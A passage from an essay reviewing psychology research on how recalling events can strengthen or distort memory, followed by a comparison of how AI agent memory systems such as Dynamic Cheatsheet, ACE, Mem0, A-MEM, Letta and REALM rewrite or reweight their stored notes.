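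McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test replaced the false detail with something new, so that people chose between, say, a hammer and a wrench. Anyone who had forgotten the hammer now had to guess, whether or not they had read about a screwdriver. If a fraction *m* of a group remembers the hammer, the expected score is:

score = *m* + (1 − *m*)/2

If 40% of each group remember the hammer, both groups should score 70%. If the false account had erased the hammer from half of those memories, only 20% of the misled group would remember it, and their score would fall to 60%.

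In McCloskey and Zaragoza's experiments, misled people did almost as well as controls on the modified test. This makes it very unlikely that false details routinely overwrite true ones. But the test could easily miss a small amount of overwriting, because half of the people who lose the memory will still guess correctly. If misinformation erased the memory of the hammer for 6 people in every 100, the score would fall by only 3 points.

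The modified test also cannot detect source confusion, because a person who wrongly believes they saw a screwdriver can't choose it. It also doesn't show whether people could have recalled the hammer unaided, since seeing the word or picture may bring back a memory they couldn't otherwise reach. These limits are serious for research on witnesses, because when a police officer asks what the man was holding, the witness has to answer unaided and can still give the false answer.

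Later researchers found signs of interference in response times. On a modified test, misled people were as accurate as controls but took longer to answer, whether they chose right or wrong. The delay fits competition between two stored details, but people might also slow down because they are looking for the suggested screwdriver and are puzzled not to find it among the options.

Wiechert and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by presenting the misleading version before the original event. If people report a false detail just because it is more active in memory, they should sometimes report it even when it comes first. But the experiment found no misinformation effect. Wiechert and colleagues think this favours either overwriting or blocking, in which a later detail hides an earlier one, though they warn that the change of order might itself explain the result. The experiment can't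 distinguish overwriting from blocking, but the results with the modified test make blocking the more likely of the two.

### Recalling the event before hearing something false

If recall strengthens a memory, a witness who has already given a statement should be harder to mislead. In 1978, Loftus and colleagues found weak evidence that recall helps memory. Some students saw slides of an accident and answered questions that never mentioned a sign shown in them. When tested up to a day later, those who had answered straight after the slides were about 15 points better at recognising the sign than those who answered just before the test. The early questions may have led them to go over the accident in their minds. But the difference was not statistically significant across all the delays.

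Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009), in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, found that recalling an event made people more susceptible to later misinformation, though they had expected recall to protect them. They showed 36 students a 40-minute episode of the TV drama *24*. Half then answered questions about 24 details, such as what a terrorist had used to knock out a flight attendant (a syringe), and received no feedback. The other half played Tetris. After about 25 minutes of other tasks, everyone heard a recap of the episode that repeated eight of the details correctly, left out eight, and changed eight. For example, the syringe might become a chloroform-soaked rag.

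Everyone then had to answer the 24 questions based on what they had seen in the video. Students who had taken the earlier test gave the false detail about 20 percentage points more often than those who had played Tetris. Chan and colleagues found a similar increase among 60 adults whose average age was over 70. *Paradoxical Effects of Testing* (2011) calls this retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

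Each person could give only one answer, so an increase in false answers doesn't show that people had lost the true ones. Chan and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 48 students, who reported everything they remembered for each question, regardless of where it came from. Students who had taken the first test still produced 21 points more misinformation. This shows that they had learned the recap better. Mentioning the chloroform was not an error here, because the instructions invited people to include it.

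Their recall of the true details gives a fairer measure of damage. The figures for details that the recap left out are approximate:

| | Recap left the detail out | Recap changed the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the video first | about 63% | 54% |
| Played Tetris | about 50% | 52% |

Recall helped people remember details that the recap left out, but this benefit almost vanished for details that the recap contradicted. Chan and colleagues argue that recall had made the original memories easier to disrupt, as reconsolidation would predict. This is reasonable, because misinformation lowered scores by about 9 points after recall and had no measurable effect without it. But people who had recalled the video still remembered as many of the contradicted details as those who had not (54% against 52%). The only harm from recall was the extra false answers people gave in the experiments where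 they had to choose one answer.

Reconsolidation also fits these results poorly because it concerns memories that have already become stable, and these students recalled the video straight after watching it. Their errors appeared in the same session, whereas in Hupbach's experiment with the blue basket they appeared only after a delay. Whatever made these students easier to mislead probably did not depend on making a stable memory changeable again.

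### Damage to the memory, or more attention to the lie

An earlier test might simply show people which details matter. Someone who has struggled to remember the terrorist's weapon may listen closely when the recap mentions it and so learn the false detail better. *Testing potentiates new learning in the misinformation paradigm* (Gordon and Thomas, 2013) tested this explanation with the same episode of *24*.

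They compared three groups of students, 89 in all. The first took the same test before and after the misleading recap. The second began with questions about related details that the recap did not alter. For example, they might say how many joints a mother had found in her daughter's room before reading a false account of where in the room she found them. The third took no test beforehand. On the final test, the groups gave these answers about details that the recap had changed:

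| Earlier test | Gave the true detail | Gave the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions | 50% | 37% |
| Related questions | 61% | 32% |
| None | 65% | 19% |

Students who had answered related questions gave far more false answers than those who had taken no earlier test, even though they had not practised recalling the altered details. This is hard to explain if recall makes people suggestible only by leaving the detail they retrieve open to change. In a second experiment, Gordon and Thomas measured how long people spent reading each sentence of the recap, and found that an earlier test affected how they divided their attention among its details. When the researchers used a test that let people report both versions, they found no sign that an earlier test had made the original details harder to recall.

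Attention probably explains much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it. In the table, students who had answered related questions gave the true detail almost as often as those with no earlier test, so most of their extra false answers replaced other wrong answers. Those who had answered the same questions also gave fewer true answers, so practising the exact detail may have done some further harm. But the difference in true answers between the two tested groups was only marginally significant and could easily be due to chance.

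Chan and LaPaglia (2013) looked for memory damage more directly by combining an earlier recall test with a final recognition test that, like McCloskey and Zaragoza's, left out the false detail. People who had recalled a detail shortly before being given a false version of it were later worse at recognising the original. Misinformation did not have this effect if they had not recalled the detail first, or if it came two days after the recall.

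These results are the best evidence from misinformation experiments that recall can expose a true memory to harm. The final test did not offer the false detail as an answer, so believing it could not by itself lower people's scores. The effect also depended on timing, which fits a reconsolidation window. But an earlier test might help people learn misinformation that follows soon afterwards, and a well-learned false detail might block recognition of the true one. The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Gordon and Thomas, who did not find reduced access to the original details. A larger experiment with both kinds of final test would be needed to settle whether the original memory suffers.

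Recall does not always make people more suggestible. Gordon and Thomas describe an experiment in which people who reviewed an event in their own words were no easier to mislead than those who did not. In another, witnesses who completed a structured written interview after watching a robbery were less susceptible to misinformation. Neither procedure included direct questions about the details the researchers later altered, so people had less reason to watch for those details in the false account. This may help explain why *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* found that earlier testing made no significant difference overall, since harm in some experiments and benefit in others can cancel out in an average.

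St Jacques, Olm and Schacter (2013), in *Neural mechanisms of reactivation-induced updating that enhance and distort memory*, had people take a museum tour and later scanned their brains while showing them photographs of stops they had visited. After these reminders, participants saw a photograph from a different tour. They rated how strongly they relived each real stop, and later judged which photographs showed places they had been.

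St Jacques and colleagues had predicted that reliving a stop more fully would make people better at recognising it but also more likely to accept the photograph from the other tour. The scans supported this link, with activity in several brain regions connecting the quality of the reminder to both true and false memories. The same act of remembering may therefore strengthen an accurate memory and make a false addition more likely. But the analysis relied on how strongly people happened to relive each stop, and some stops may have been both easier to relive and easier to confuse with others. People could also wrongly add a stop to the tour without their memory of a real one having changed.

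### Warnings and corrections

*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* reports that warning people about misinformation after they had received it significantly reduced its effect. If a warning helps people recall the true detail, the false one cannot have overwritten it. But a warning can also improve test scores without improving recall. On a test with two options, someone who learns that the questionnaire was misleading can reject the yield sign it mentioned and pick the stop sign without remembering seeing either sign.

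Warnings don't always work. Ost and colleagues showed 120 students security footage of a robbery at a jewellery shop and misled them about some of its details, either in writing or through an actor in a group discussion. A week later, half of the students heard a medium-strength warning before taking the memory tests again. The warning didn't noticeably change how often they endorsed the false details. All the students had taken the same tests in the first session, so some may have been remembering their earlier answers by the time the warning came.

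Blatant misinformation does not reliably put people on guard. Early research suggested that people reject it and that seeing it makes them more alert to subtler errors, which researchers called an inoculation effect. But Loftus (2025), in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, discusses a replication by O'Donnell and Chan that found neither result.

Giving people the right answer may work better than telling them to be careful, and an earlier attempt at recall can help. Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from errors?*, had 120 students read sentences such as "The baby stayed awake all night," which people often remember as saying that the baby cried. Some students then filled in missing words from memory, while others read new versions of the sentences, half of which were wrong. Half of each group saw the original sentences again as a correction.

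On the final test, corrections reduced errors more among students who had tried to recall the sentences than among those who had only read them. In a second experiment, Maraver and colleagues ensured that both groups encountered the same errors, and corrections again worked better for people who had answered for themselves. Trying to recall something seems to help people learn the information that follows, whether it is true or false. But the students' errors were their own inferences, so it is unclear whether corrections would work as well against a false detail from someone else.

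## Retrieval-induced distortion: recalling the last recall instead of the event

People can supply false details themselves, like the students who remembered a baby crying when the sentence said only that it stayed awake. Someone who gives such an answer may later remember the answer too. Suppose a wedding guest tells a friend that the bride's uncle gave the first toast, when it was her brother. A year later, the guest may remember that conversation better than the toast and name the uncle again.

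This would be retrieval-induced distortion. The error comes from the person's own answer, so nobody else has to supply false information, and the original trace doesn't have to become labile. According to multiple trace theory, which Nadel, Campbell and Ryan (2007) tested in *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition*, each retrieval creates a new trace, which can include details the person produced by mistake. The guest could therefore have an intact trace of the brother's toast and a newer one of naming the uncle, and recall whichever comes to mind more easily.

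### Placing objects from memory

Bridge and Paller tested memory for the positions of objects on a screen because they could measure an answer's distance from both the true position and an earlier answer. In their three-day experiment, each object had a true position within a square about 16 cm across. On the first day, participants dragged each object to where they thought it went, and it then jumped to its true position. They repeated this until they placed the object within 3.9 cm of that position twice in a row, which took about three attempts.

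After a 15-minute break, participants placed every object once more, this time without feedback. They also received no feedback in the tests on the next two days. The average error was 3.59 cm on the first day, 4.73 cm on the second and 5.01 cm on the third.

For the 120 objects that people had placed on the second day, the average error on the third day was slightly lower, at 4.92 cm. But people placed these objects an average of only 3.59 cm from where they had put them the day before. More than half were within 2 cm of the previous day's position, compared with around 30% within 2 cm of the true position.

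The extra recall still made people more accurate, so *D* was negative. People were more accurate for objects they had placed on the second day than for objects they had not seen that day. Accuracy for objects they had seen but not moved fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. People had also recalled all the objects several times on the first day, so the experiment measured the effect of one more recall, not of recall compared with none. If that recall distorted these memories, it did so by making the answers lean towards an earlier mistake, even though they were closer to the truth than they would otherwise have been.

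### Had the memory already shifted?

Most of these objects (69%) ended up closer to the second-day answer than to the truth, but that could also happen if the second day's recall changed nothing. Suppose that by the second day a person's memory of an object's position has slipped a distance *d* from the truth, and that it then stays where it is. Each answer lands a typical distance *s* from the remembered spot, in a random direction, because nobody places objects perfectly. The typical distances of the third-day answer are then:

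from the true position: √(*d*² + *s*²)

from the second-day answer: √(2*s*²)

The third-day answer tends to be closer to the earlier answer whenever *d* is larger than *s*. If *d* is 4 cm and *s* is 2.5 cm, the two distances are 4.7 cm and 3.5 cm, close to the 4.92 cm and 3.59 cm that Bridge and Paller measured. This is only a rough check, because the formulas give root-mean-square distances, which weight large errors more heavily than an ordinary average, and errors varied a lot between objects. But it shows that if a memory had shifted before the second session, that shift could produce most of the pattern by itself.

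Bridge and Paller accept that they cannot rule this out. They suggest that the memory may have deteriorated before the second session, and that recall then let people rehearse a position that was already wrong. They checked whether the pattern came mainly from objects whose positions people had forgotten by then, and found that it did not. The average second-day error was 4.68 cm for objects that later ended up nearer the earlier answer and 4.90 cm for the rest, which was not a significant difference. Badly forgotten objects are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but this check would not detect a small, steady drift in memory.

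The researchers also recorded electrical activity from 32 points on the scalp while people recalled the positions on the second day. Between 400 and 700 milliseconds after an object appeared, the voltage was more positive if the person went on to place it accurately. Between 700 and 1,000 milliseconds, it was more positive for objects the person would put in nearly the same place the next day. The voltage in neither period predicted how close the next day's answer would be to the true position.

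Bridge and Paller interpret the later signal as a sign that the brain was storing the retrieved position. The signal might instead reflect how firm the memory already was, since a person with a firm memory of a wrong position would probably repeat it the next day. Bridge and Paller concede that the signal would look the same whether the wrong position arose during that recall or earlier. The evidence that accuracy and repetition involve different brain processes is also limited. The two effects had different patterns across the scalp in the earlier period, but when the researchers compared each effect at its own peak time, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

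Tambini, Berners-Lee and Davachi (2017) found the same behaviour in a separate laboratory. In *Brief targeted memory reactivation during the awake state enhances memory stability*, they taught 23 people the positions of 18 objects and tested them straight after training and again the next day. In 73.6% of the next day's trials, people placed the object closer to where they had put it in the first test than to its true position.

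Overnight drift before the first test can't explain this, because the test immediately followed training. But people may have learned slightly wrong positions, since training for an object ended once they had placed it within about 5 cm twice in a row. Tambini and her colleagues also tested every object on the first day, so they had no untested objects for comparison. Between two rounds of testing on the second day, answers moved further from the true positions but not reliably further from the first day's answers. Retrieval-induced distortion would predict this, although the difference between the two trends was only just significant.

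An experiment could settle the question by making second-day answers less exact for a random selection of objects, for example by giving people very little time to place them. If people remember their own answers, the extra error should carry over to the third day. If they are only recalling a memory that had already changed, the extra error should disappear when they have enough time to answer.

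### Retelling "The War of the Ghosts"

In experiments Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale told in a style unfamiliar to them, and then wrote it down from memory several times. Their versions usually became shorter and more conventional, and details disappeared, changed or were added. Distortions grew with time and with further attempts, according to Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*.

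Bartlett printed sample accounts but no totals for the whole group, and several later researchers failed to reproduce his results. Bergman and Roediger (1999) reproduced them in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* They tested people after 15 minutes, a week and six months, and found that a larger share of what people wrote was distorted after longer delays. At long delays, people also added new statements. This confirms what Bartlett saw, but it doesn't alone show that retelling caused the distortion, because people may distort a story after six months even if they have never retold it.

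The time between retellings seems to matter more than the number of retellings. In 1913, Ballard found that people recalled more of a poem over repeated tests, the reverse of the decline Bartlett found with prose. Wheeler and Roediger (1992), in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, investigated whether the type of material or the interval between tests explained the disagreement, and concluded that it was mainly the interval. In a related thesis, *Reconciling the work of Ballard and Bartlett* (1991), recall improved across tests in all three experiments when the tests took place in one session. So the losses Bartlett found probably came more from forgetting between retellings than from the retellings themselves.

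There is also evidence that people who retell something don't rely entirely on their last version. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared one person recalling the same material repeatedly with a chain in which each person learned the previous person's version and passed on their own. The chain lost more of the original and produced more distortion relative to what people got right. This may be because a person recalling alone could still draw on a memory of the original, while everyone after the first person in the chain had only someone else's version. However, the chain also gave each new person a chance to mishear or misunderstand.

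Bartlett did not think memory was always unreliable. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that he described several cases of detailed, accurate recall and tried to explain them with the same theory, in which people use their general knowledge to reconstruct what happened.

General knowledge can also distort a memory without repeated recall. In *Effects of a narrative template on memory for the time of movie scenes* (2022), people watched a film with the ending removed and then judged when scenes had occurred. They tended to place the scenes too early, apparently because the shortened film conflicted with their idea of how a whole film runs. The bias was present immediately after viewing, and neither a delay nor repeated testing made it worse.

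Denis and colleagues compared students who retold a story soon after hearing it with others who did not. They played "The War of the Ghosts" twice to 114 students. Fifteen minutes later, about half of them wrote down everything they could remember. All of them did so twelve hours after the first session. Some students spent those twelve hours awake during the day, and others slept overnight. The researchers divided the story into 42 statements and scored the students' accounts against them without knowing who had retold the story earlier.

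Among students who stayed awake, those who had already written the story down got an average of 1.32 more statements right than those who had not. They also made 1.33 more inferences, plausible additions that the story never states, such as one of the young men getting into the canoe. But they added fewer entirely new elements, such as guns in a battle where the story mentions only bows and arrows. Sleep without an early retelling produced similar increases in accurate statements and inferences, and combining sleep with an early retelling had no further effect.

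The extra inferences, which Denis and colleagues describe as distortion, may be a by-product of remembering more of the story. A student who has forgotten the canoe can't infer who got into it. When students wrote two accounts, the second had fewer statements than the first, but the researchers found no other significant changes. The inferences were probably already in the first account, and writing them down may have preserved them along with the accurate statements. Scores were very low, at about two or three accurate statements out of 42, because a statement counted as accurate only if the student had nearly reproduced its wording. No group heard the story again instead of recalling it, so any further contact with the material might have had the same benefit.

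### How recall can strengthen and distort a memory

Recalling something often improves later memory more than studying it again does, a finding psychologists call the testing effect. The same process could preserve errors. If a student recalls eight facts correctly and two incorrectly, and nobody corrects her, the practice may help her remember all ten answers, including the two wrong ones. She will still know more than a student who never practised. Bridge and Paller cite experiments in which people who chose a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test often gave it again on later tests.

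In *Decomposing parietal memory reactivation to predict consequences of remembering*, Lee, Samide and colleagues measured both effects in the same people. Their 55 participants studied words paired with pictures, such as a photograph of Barack Obama. For a randomly chosen half of the pairs, they then saw the word and tried to picture the photograph, once shortly after studying it and twice more later. The next day, they looked at a series of pictures and said whether they had seen each one before. Some were the originals, some were different photographs of the same person, place or object, and others were entirely new.

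Participants were sure they had seen 48% of the original pictures they had practised recalling and 38% of those they had not. They were also wrongly sure they had seen 23% of the similar photographs when they had practised recalling the original, and 19% when they had not. The researchers chose the pictures for practice at random, so recall almost certainly caused both increases. It made one kind of error more common but improved memory overall, because correct answers increased more. The benefit would have looked much greater if the only wrong answers on the test had been entirely new pictures.

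This is better evidence of harm than the 69% in Bridge and Paller's experiment, because Lee and colleagues compared recalled pictures with similar ones that were not recalled. But they asked people only how vividly they remembered each picture, so they had no record of what people had imagined. Someone who later accepted the wrong photograph of Obama might have been remembering an inaccurate mental image from the day before. Or the practice might have strengthened the memory of having seen Obama but not the details that distinguished one photograph from another.

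Brain scans give some support to the idea that practice can strengthen the general memory of something without strengthening its details. Lee and colleagues looked at activity in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, while people recalled the pictures. When the activity resembled the pattern for that particular picture, people were more likely to reject the similar photograph the next day. When it resembled the pattern for the picture's general category, such as faces, they tended to accept it, although this second result was not quite significant. Recalling specific details vividly may therefore protect a memory, while vaguer recall may leave it open to confusion.

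Recall can also protect a memory from later changes, as Siestrup and colleagues (2023) note in *Solidity Meets Surprise*. *Interpolated retrieval retroactively increases recall and promotes cross-episode memory interdependence* (2023) reports a consistent result. People learned a list of word pairs and then a second list in which some words had new partners. If they noticed a change and recalled the old partner while learning the new one, they were more likely to remember the old partner at the end. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because well-remembered pairs are easy to recall on both occasions. But noticing a change may help people store both versions and keep track of which came first. The viewers of *24* who became easier to mislead after a memory test were not told to look for changes in the recap.

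### Consistency and accuracy

An account is consistent if it matches what the person said before, and accurate if it matches what happened. A person who makes the same mistake every time is consistent but inaccurate. If people are partly remembering their earlier answers rather than the event, repeated recall should make their accounts more consistent, whether or not those accounts are accurate.

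In a study by Nadel and colleagues, twelve people aged between 40 and 63 described events from their lives, such as a wedding or a first flight, that had happened at least two years earlier. They described twelve of these events again each week for a month. Their accounts grew longer and more detailed over the first three sessions and then levelled off. They also repeated a growing share of the details they had given the previous week. After the first session, they made fewer remarks that expressed doubt, such as "I think this was".

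Participants might have talked more because they had got used to the interviews. To check this, the researchers asked them on day 28 to describe another twelve events for the first time. These accounts were neither longer nor more detailed than the first accounts from a month earlier, so repeated recall probably explains the increase. However, the main analysis treated each memory as a separate observation, and some differences were no longer significant when the researchers averaged across each person's memories.

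Nadel and colleagues did not check whether any of the details were true. People may have remembered more of the event each time, as they often do when they recall pictures or poems repeatedly. They may also have settled on a story, filled its gaps with plausible details and then learned it by heart. The researchers compare the increasingly consistent accounts to a script. Both explanations fit a longer account with fewer doubts, which a listener could easily take as a sign of accuracy.

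Tambini and colleagues provide a more direct example of memories becoming more consistent without clearly becoming more accurate. After the first test, they flashed some of the objects on the screen for a twentieth of a second while people did an unrelated task. The next day, people placed these objects closer to their earlier answers than they did the other objects. But the average distance from the true positions did not differ reliably between the two sets. The brief reminder seems to have stabilized people's memories, including the errors in them.

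Outside the laboratory, people often retell events to amuse or persuade others, which may encourage them to leave things out or exaggerate. Nadel and colleagues mention a proposal that such retelling distorts memory while careful recall in a laboratory preserves it, but they found little experimental evidence for the distinction. They also describe Ulric Neisser's study of John Dean, a Watergate witness who gave exhaustive accounts of events in the Nixon administration. Dean was highly confident, and he was right about who had known and done what, but Neisser found that most of the details were wrong.

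## What agents do to their notes when they read them

A person who tells a story may unintentionally form a new memory of telling it. An agent's notes change through use only if someone designed its software to write notes as well as read them. Few published designs rewrite a note every time the agent reads it.

### What sets off a change, and what it changes

An agent may update its notes when it reads them, when new information arrives, when it finishes a task, or on a schedule. The furniture shop's agent edits the customer's line whenever it reads that line. It could instead wait until she writes to say she is back on day shifts, until it has completed her order, or until a weekly update on Sunday night.

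Designs also differ in how much of the stored text an update can change. An agent can add a note and leave the rest alone, edit or delete a single note, or rewrite the whole store. Rewriting the whole store can change any note, including those unrelated to the current task. Some systems change only the links between notes or the notes' ranking in searches, which keeps the wording intact but affects which notes the agent finds.

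When an agent edits a note only because it was reading it, it has no new information to add. It is working from the old line and perhaps the current task, so at best the edit makes the same point more clearly, and it may leave something out. An edit prompted by the customer's message can also lose detail, but it may correct the note.

Researchers can separate searches, writes and later retrievals in software. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), for example, treats them as distinct events.

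### Dynamic Cheatsheet: a rewrite for every question

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave language models a single document of tips and code to consult while they worked through a series of problems. In the cumulative version, the model reads the document and answers a problem. A second call to the model, the curator, then receives the document, the problem and the answer, and writes the document's next version. With *M* for the document, *x* for the problem and *y* for the answer:

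*y*ᵢ = Gen(*x*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ)

*M*ᵢ₊₁ = Cur(*M*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Nobody tells the curator whether the answer was right, so it has to judge for itself what is worth keeping.

In the retrieval version, the rewrite comes before the answer. The system finds the three most similar past problems, along with the answers the model gave, and passes them to the curator with the new problem and the current document. The model then answers using the new version:

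*M*ᵢ = Cur(*M*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ)

*y*ᵢ = Gen(*x*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ)

Here *R* stands for the past problems and answers. The model always rewrites the document just before answering from it, which is very close to a rewrite on every read. But the curator sees a new problem and some earlier solutions as well as the old document, while the shop's agent has only its last version of the line.

A rewrite can also leave most of the text unchanged. Suzgun and colleagues compared successive documents that GPT-4o wrote while solving Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. The documents changed little after the first few rounds. By then the model had saved a short Python program that solves the puzzle, and its accuracy with the retrieval version was 99%, compared with 10% when it had no document and only minimal instructions. An agent can therefore rewrite its memory often and keep it useful,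 at least when one program answers every question, but a file on several hundred customers has far more small details that a rewrite could lose.

Suzgun and colleagues also noticed that, when rewriting its notes, the model sometimes wrote a phrase such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying out the old material. If the system keeps only the latest document, that material is lost. The retrieval version could recover some of it from its record of past problems and answers, but the cumulative version keeps no such record.

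### ACE: new lessons and a running score

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed ACE, the system described in *Agentic Context Engineering*, partly to avoid rewriting an agent's notes in full. They blame full rewrites for "context collapse", a sudden loss of detail from the notes. ACE keeps a playbook of separate bullet points, each with an identifier and two counters that record how often it has helped and how often it has done harm.

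The same model plays three roles. In an example from its instructions, the task is to count a user's Spotify playlists. The Generator reads the playbook and writes code that checks only the first ten pages of results, so it misses some playlists. The Reflector compares the result with the correct one, finds the cause, and labels each bullet the Generator relied on as helpful, harmful or neutral. The Curator then writes any lesson the playbook lacks, in this case to keep going until no pages are left. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, adds the new bullet.

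The instructions give the Curator only one operation, adding a bullet, so existing bullets usually keep their wording, although their counters change as the agent uses them. A separate step compares bullets for similarity and merges or removes near-duplicates, and ACE may prune old or harmful bullets when the playbook gets too long. A lesson can therefore disappear from the playbook, but no model has to paraphrase it after every task.

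### Mem0: reading old notes in order to replace them

Mem0, one of the products that recorded hedged remarks as facts in Kwon's tests, used to combine reading and rewriting. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that started an update after each new pair of messages, usually one from the user and one from the assistant. A model received the pair, ten earlier messages and a running summary of the conversation, and picked out facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system retrieved the ten most similar stored memories. The model then chose whether to add the fact, update an old memory, delete one, or do nothing. A separate process periodically refreshed the summary.

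If the shop's customer wrote that she had gone back to day shifts, this version of Mem0 would probably retrieve the line about her night shifts and could replace it with a new one. It would have to read the old line before replacing it, but her message would prompt it to do both. If she asked only when her sofa was coming, the system would still check her message for facts, but it should find nothing about her shifts and leave that line unchanged.

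Mem0 has since stopped overwriting memories and now only adds new ones, according to *Platform*, its guide for customers moving to the new version. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both facts and when each applied. Mem0 dates the change to April 2026 in the description of its open-source package.

The company reports that its score on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, rose from 71.4 to 91.6. But the new version also searches its memories differently and stores more of what the agent says, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the improvement came from ending overwrites.

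In Mem0's current product, reading a memory still affects its rank in later searches. According to the product page, recently accessed memories rise slightly and idle ones sink. All of them stay in the store, and their wording does not change.

### A-MEM and Letta

*A-MEM* (2025) describes a system modelled on the Zettelkasten, a card index whose notes refer to one another. When a new note arrives, a model gives it keywords, tags and a short description of its context. The system then finds the most similar existing notes, and the model selects which of them to link to the new one. The model may also revise the descriptions and tags of those older notes based on the new note.

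The released code does this with two calls to the model for each new memory, according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). The second call handles the links and any revisions to a neighbour's description and tags. Searching the store doesn't use a language model, so looking up a note doesn't rewrite it.

An A-MEM note may therefore change many times even if nobody consults it, because similar notes keep arriving. Counting how often the agent had used each note would not show how often the note had changed. Any damage would also be easy to miss, since the note's own text could be intact while the description beside it had become misleading.

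Letta, which grew out of MemGPT, lets the model choose what to keep in its limited core memory and what to archive. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes Letta's three tiers of memory. Core memory is always in the context window, recall memory holds the conversation history, and archival memory holds long-term facts. The model moves information between them by calling functions.

This design has no fixed trigger for updates, so a model might revise a note as soon as it reads it or leave it alone for a year. Because core memory is always in view, the model reads it at every step and would be editing constantly if every read required a write. A researcher would need logs of Letta agents at work to find out how often they revise what they have read.

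### REALM: stronger and weaker links after each retrieval

Song and colleagues modeled their system, REALM, on reconsolidation, and it updates its memory after every question it answers. REALM stores memories as points in a network. Each point represents a person or thing, a single event, a longer episode, or a fact. Links between points record relationships, such as one event causing another, and each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how certain or strong the relationship is.

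To answer a question, REALM first searches for promising starting points. If they don't contain enough evidence, it follows links to other memories until the model rates the evidence as sufficient or the search reaches its limit. It then ranks the memories it has found and uses at most ten to answer.

Afterwards, the model looks at those memories again, together with the question and answer. It identifies their common topic, picks out which ones supplied key evidence and which were misleading, and proposes changes to the links between them. For each change, it gives a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. If *w* is a link's current weight and *w*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest weight allowed, the new weight is:

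for a new link: 0.8*c*

for a strengthened link: *w* + *c*(1 − *w*)

for a weakened link: *w* − *c*(*w* − *w*ₘᵢₙ)

If a link has a weight of 0.5 and the model strengthens it with a confidence of 0.6, the weight rises to 0.8. If the same thing happens after the next question, the weight rises only to 0.92, so each repeat adds less. With the paper's settings, the first increase would add about 0.1 to the ranking score of a memory that REALM reached through that link.

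The paper is not entirely consistent about these numbers. Its pseudocode shrinks weakened links towards zero instead of a minimum, and its instructions to the model set a new link's weight equal to the confidence, without the 0.8. None of these versions changes the wording of a memory, and the instructions for this step forbid the model to change a memory's content or delete a link.

The shop's note would therefore keep the words "on night shifts until spring" however often REALM consulted it. But suppose the customer's preference and her shifts were separate, linked memories. If the agent kept answering questions about her deliveries without needing to know her shifts, the model might weaken the link until searches stopped following it. The reason for her preference would still be stored, but the agent might no longer find it. This would be a retrieval failure, like that of the mice whose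 fear returned when researchers activated the right cells with light.

REALM protects the text of its memories when it reads them, but it can lose some of their wording when new information arrives. The model may add the information as a separate memory, merge it with an existing one, or skip it. The instructions favour adding when the model is uncertain, because a mistaken merge may lose information for good.

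### Does changing the links help?

Song and colleagues tested REALM on two sets of questions about past conversations. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about ten long dialogues, and the version of LongMemEval they used has 500 questions, each with its own conversation history (*MEMOIR*, 2026). They left out questions that could not be answered from the conversations. GPT-4o-mini both ran the system and marked the answers.

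| | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing system | 68.80% | 63.80% |
| REALM without link updates after retrieval | 73.96% | 62.98% |
| REALM with link updates after retrieval | 75.97% | 65.11% |

REALM was about five points ahead on LoCoMo even without the updates, so most of its lead there comes from other parts of its design. On LongMemEval, REALM without the updates would have finished slightly behind the best competitor. Song and colleagues took several competitors' scores from other papers, so the comparison of REALM with and without the updates is more trustworthy than the comparison with competitors.

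That comparison is close to the test of distortion through use, *D*, because both versions read their memories but only one changed them as a result. Measured as a difference in error, *D* was about −2 percentage points on each test, so the changes that followed reading reduced error on average.

The gains varied by type of question. On LoCoMo, the updates added about five points on questions that required combining several memories and half a point on questions that needed only one, which makes sense if the benefit comes from better links. The largest gain on LongMemEval was 6.66 points, on questions about users' preferences. But the percentages fit a category of 30 questions, in which case the gain was two more correct answers.

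A more serious weakness of the LongMemEval result is that REALM's practice was aimed at the right part of the memory. Each history comes with just one question, so REALM would normally have no earlier retrievals to learn from. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 write one to six practice questions for each history, based on the session that contained the evidence for the real question. In ordinary use, many earlier questions would be about something else and might change the links in useless or harmful ways. Even with the targeted practice, the overall gain was only about ten questions.

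LoCoMo gives better evidence, because the practice comes from the benchmark's own questions and REALM answers each one only once. Song and colleagues also shuffled the order of the questions and found that the scores changed little. However, they report this check only for the version with updates, so it doesn't show how much the gain varies. They also don't make clear whether the feedback REALM receives after each question includes the correct answer. A shop's agent would seldom have the correct answer, and without it a model might strengthen the links that led it to a mistake.

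The links could also make little difference on LoCoMo, because REALM found about 85% of the relevant evidence at its starting points. When it had to search further, the updates only slightly increased how often it found the evidence, but they raised the share of correct answers by about 20% when it did find it. Song and colleagues conclude that the updates mainly improved how well the retrieved memories fitted together. That would help explain why the updates helped more on questions that needed several memories than on those that needed only one.

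### Other systems that borrow the word

*HiMem* (2026) uses "reconsolidation" to mean something quite different. It describes an agent that keeps both short notes and raw episodes. If the notes don't contain the answer to a question but the episodes do, the system extracts the missing fact, checks it for conflicts, and writes it into the notes. A read therefore changes the notes only when it fails to find the answer there. The new wording comes from the original record, whereas the shop's agent works from its own last paraphrase.

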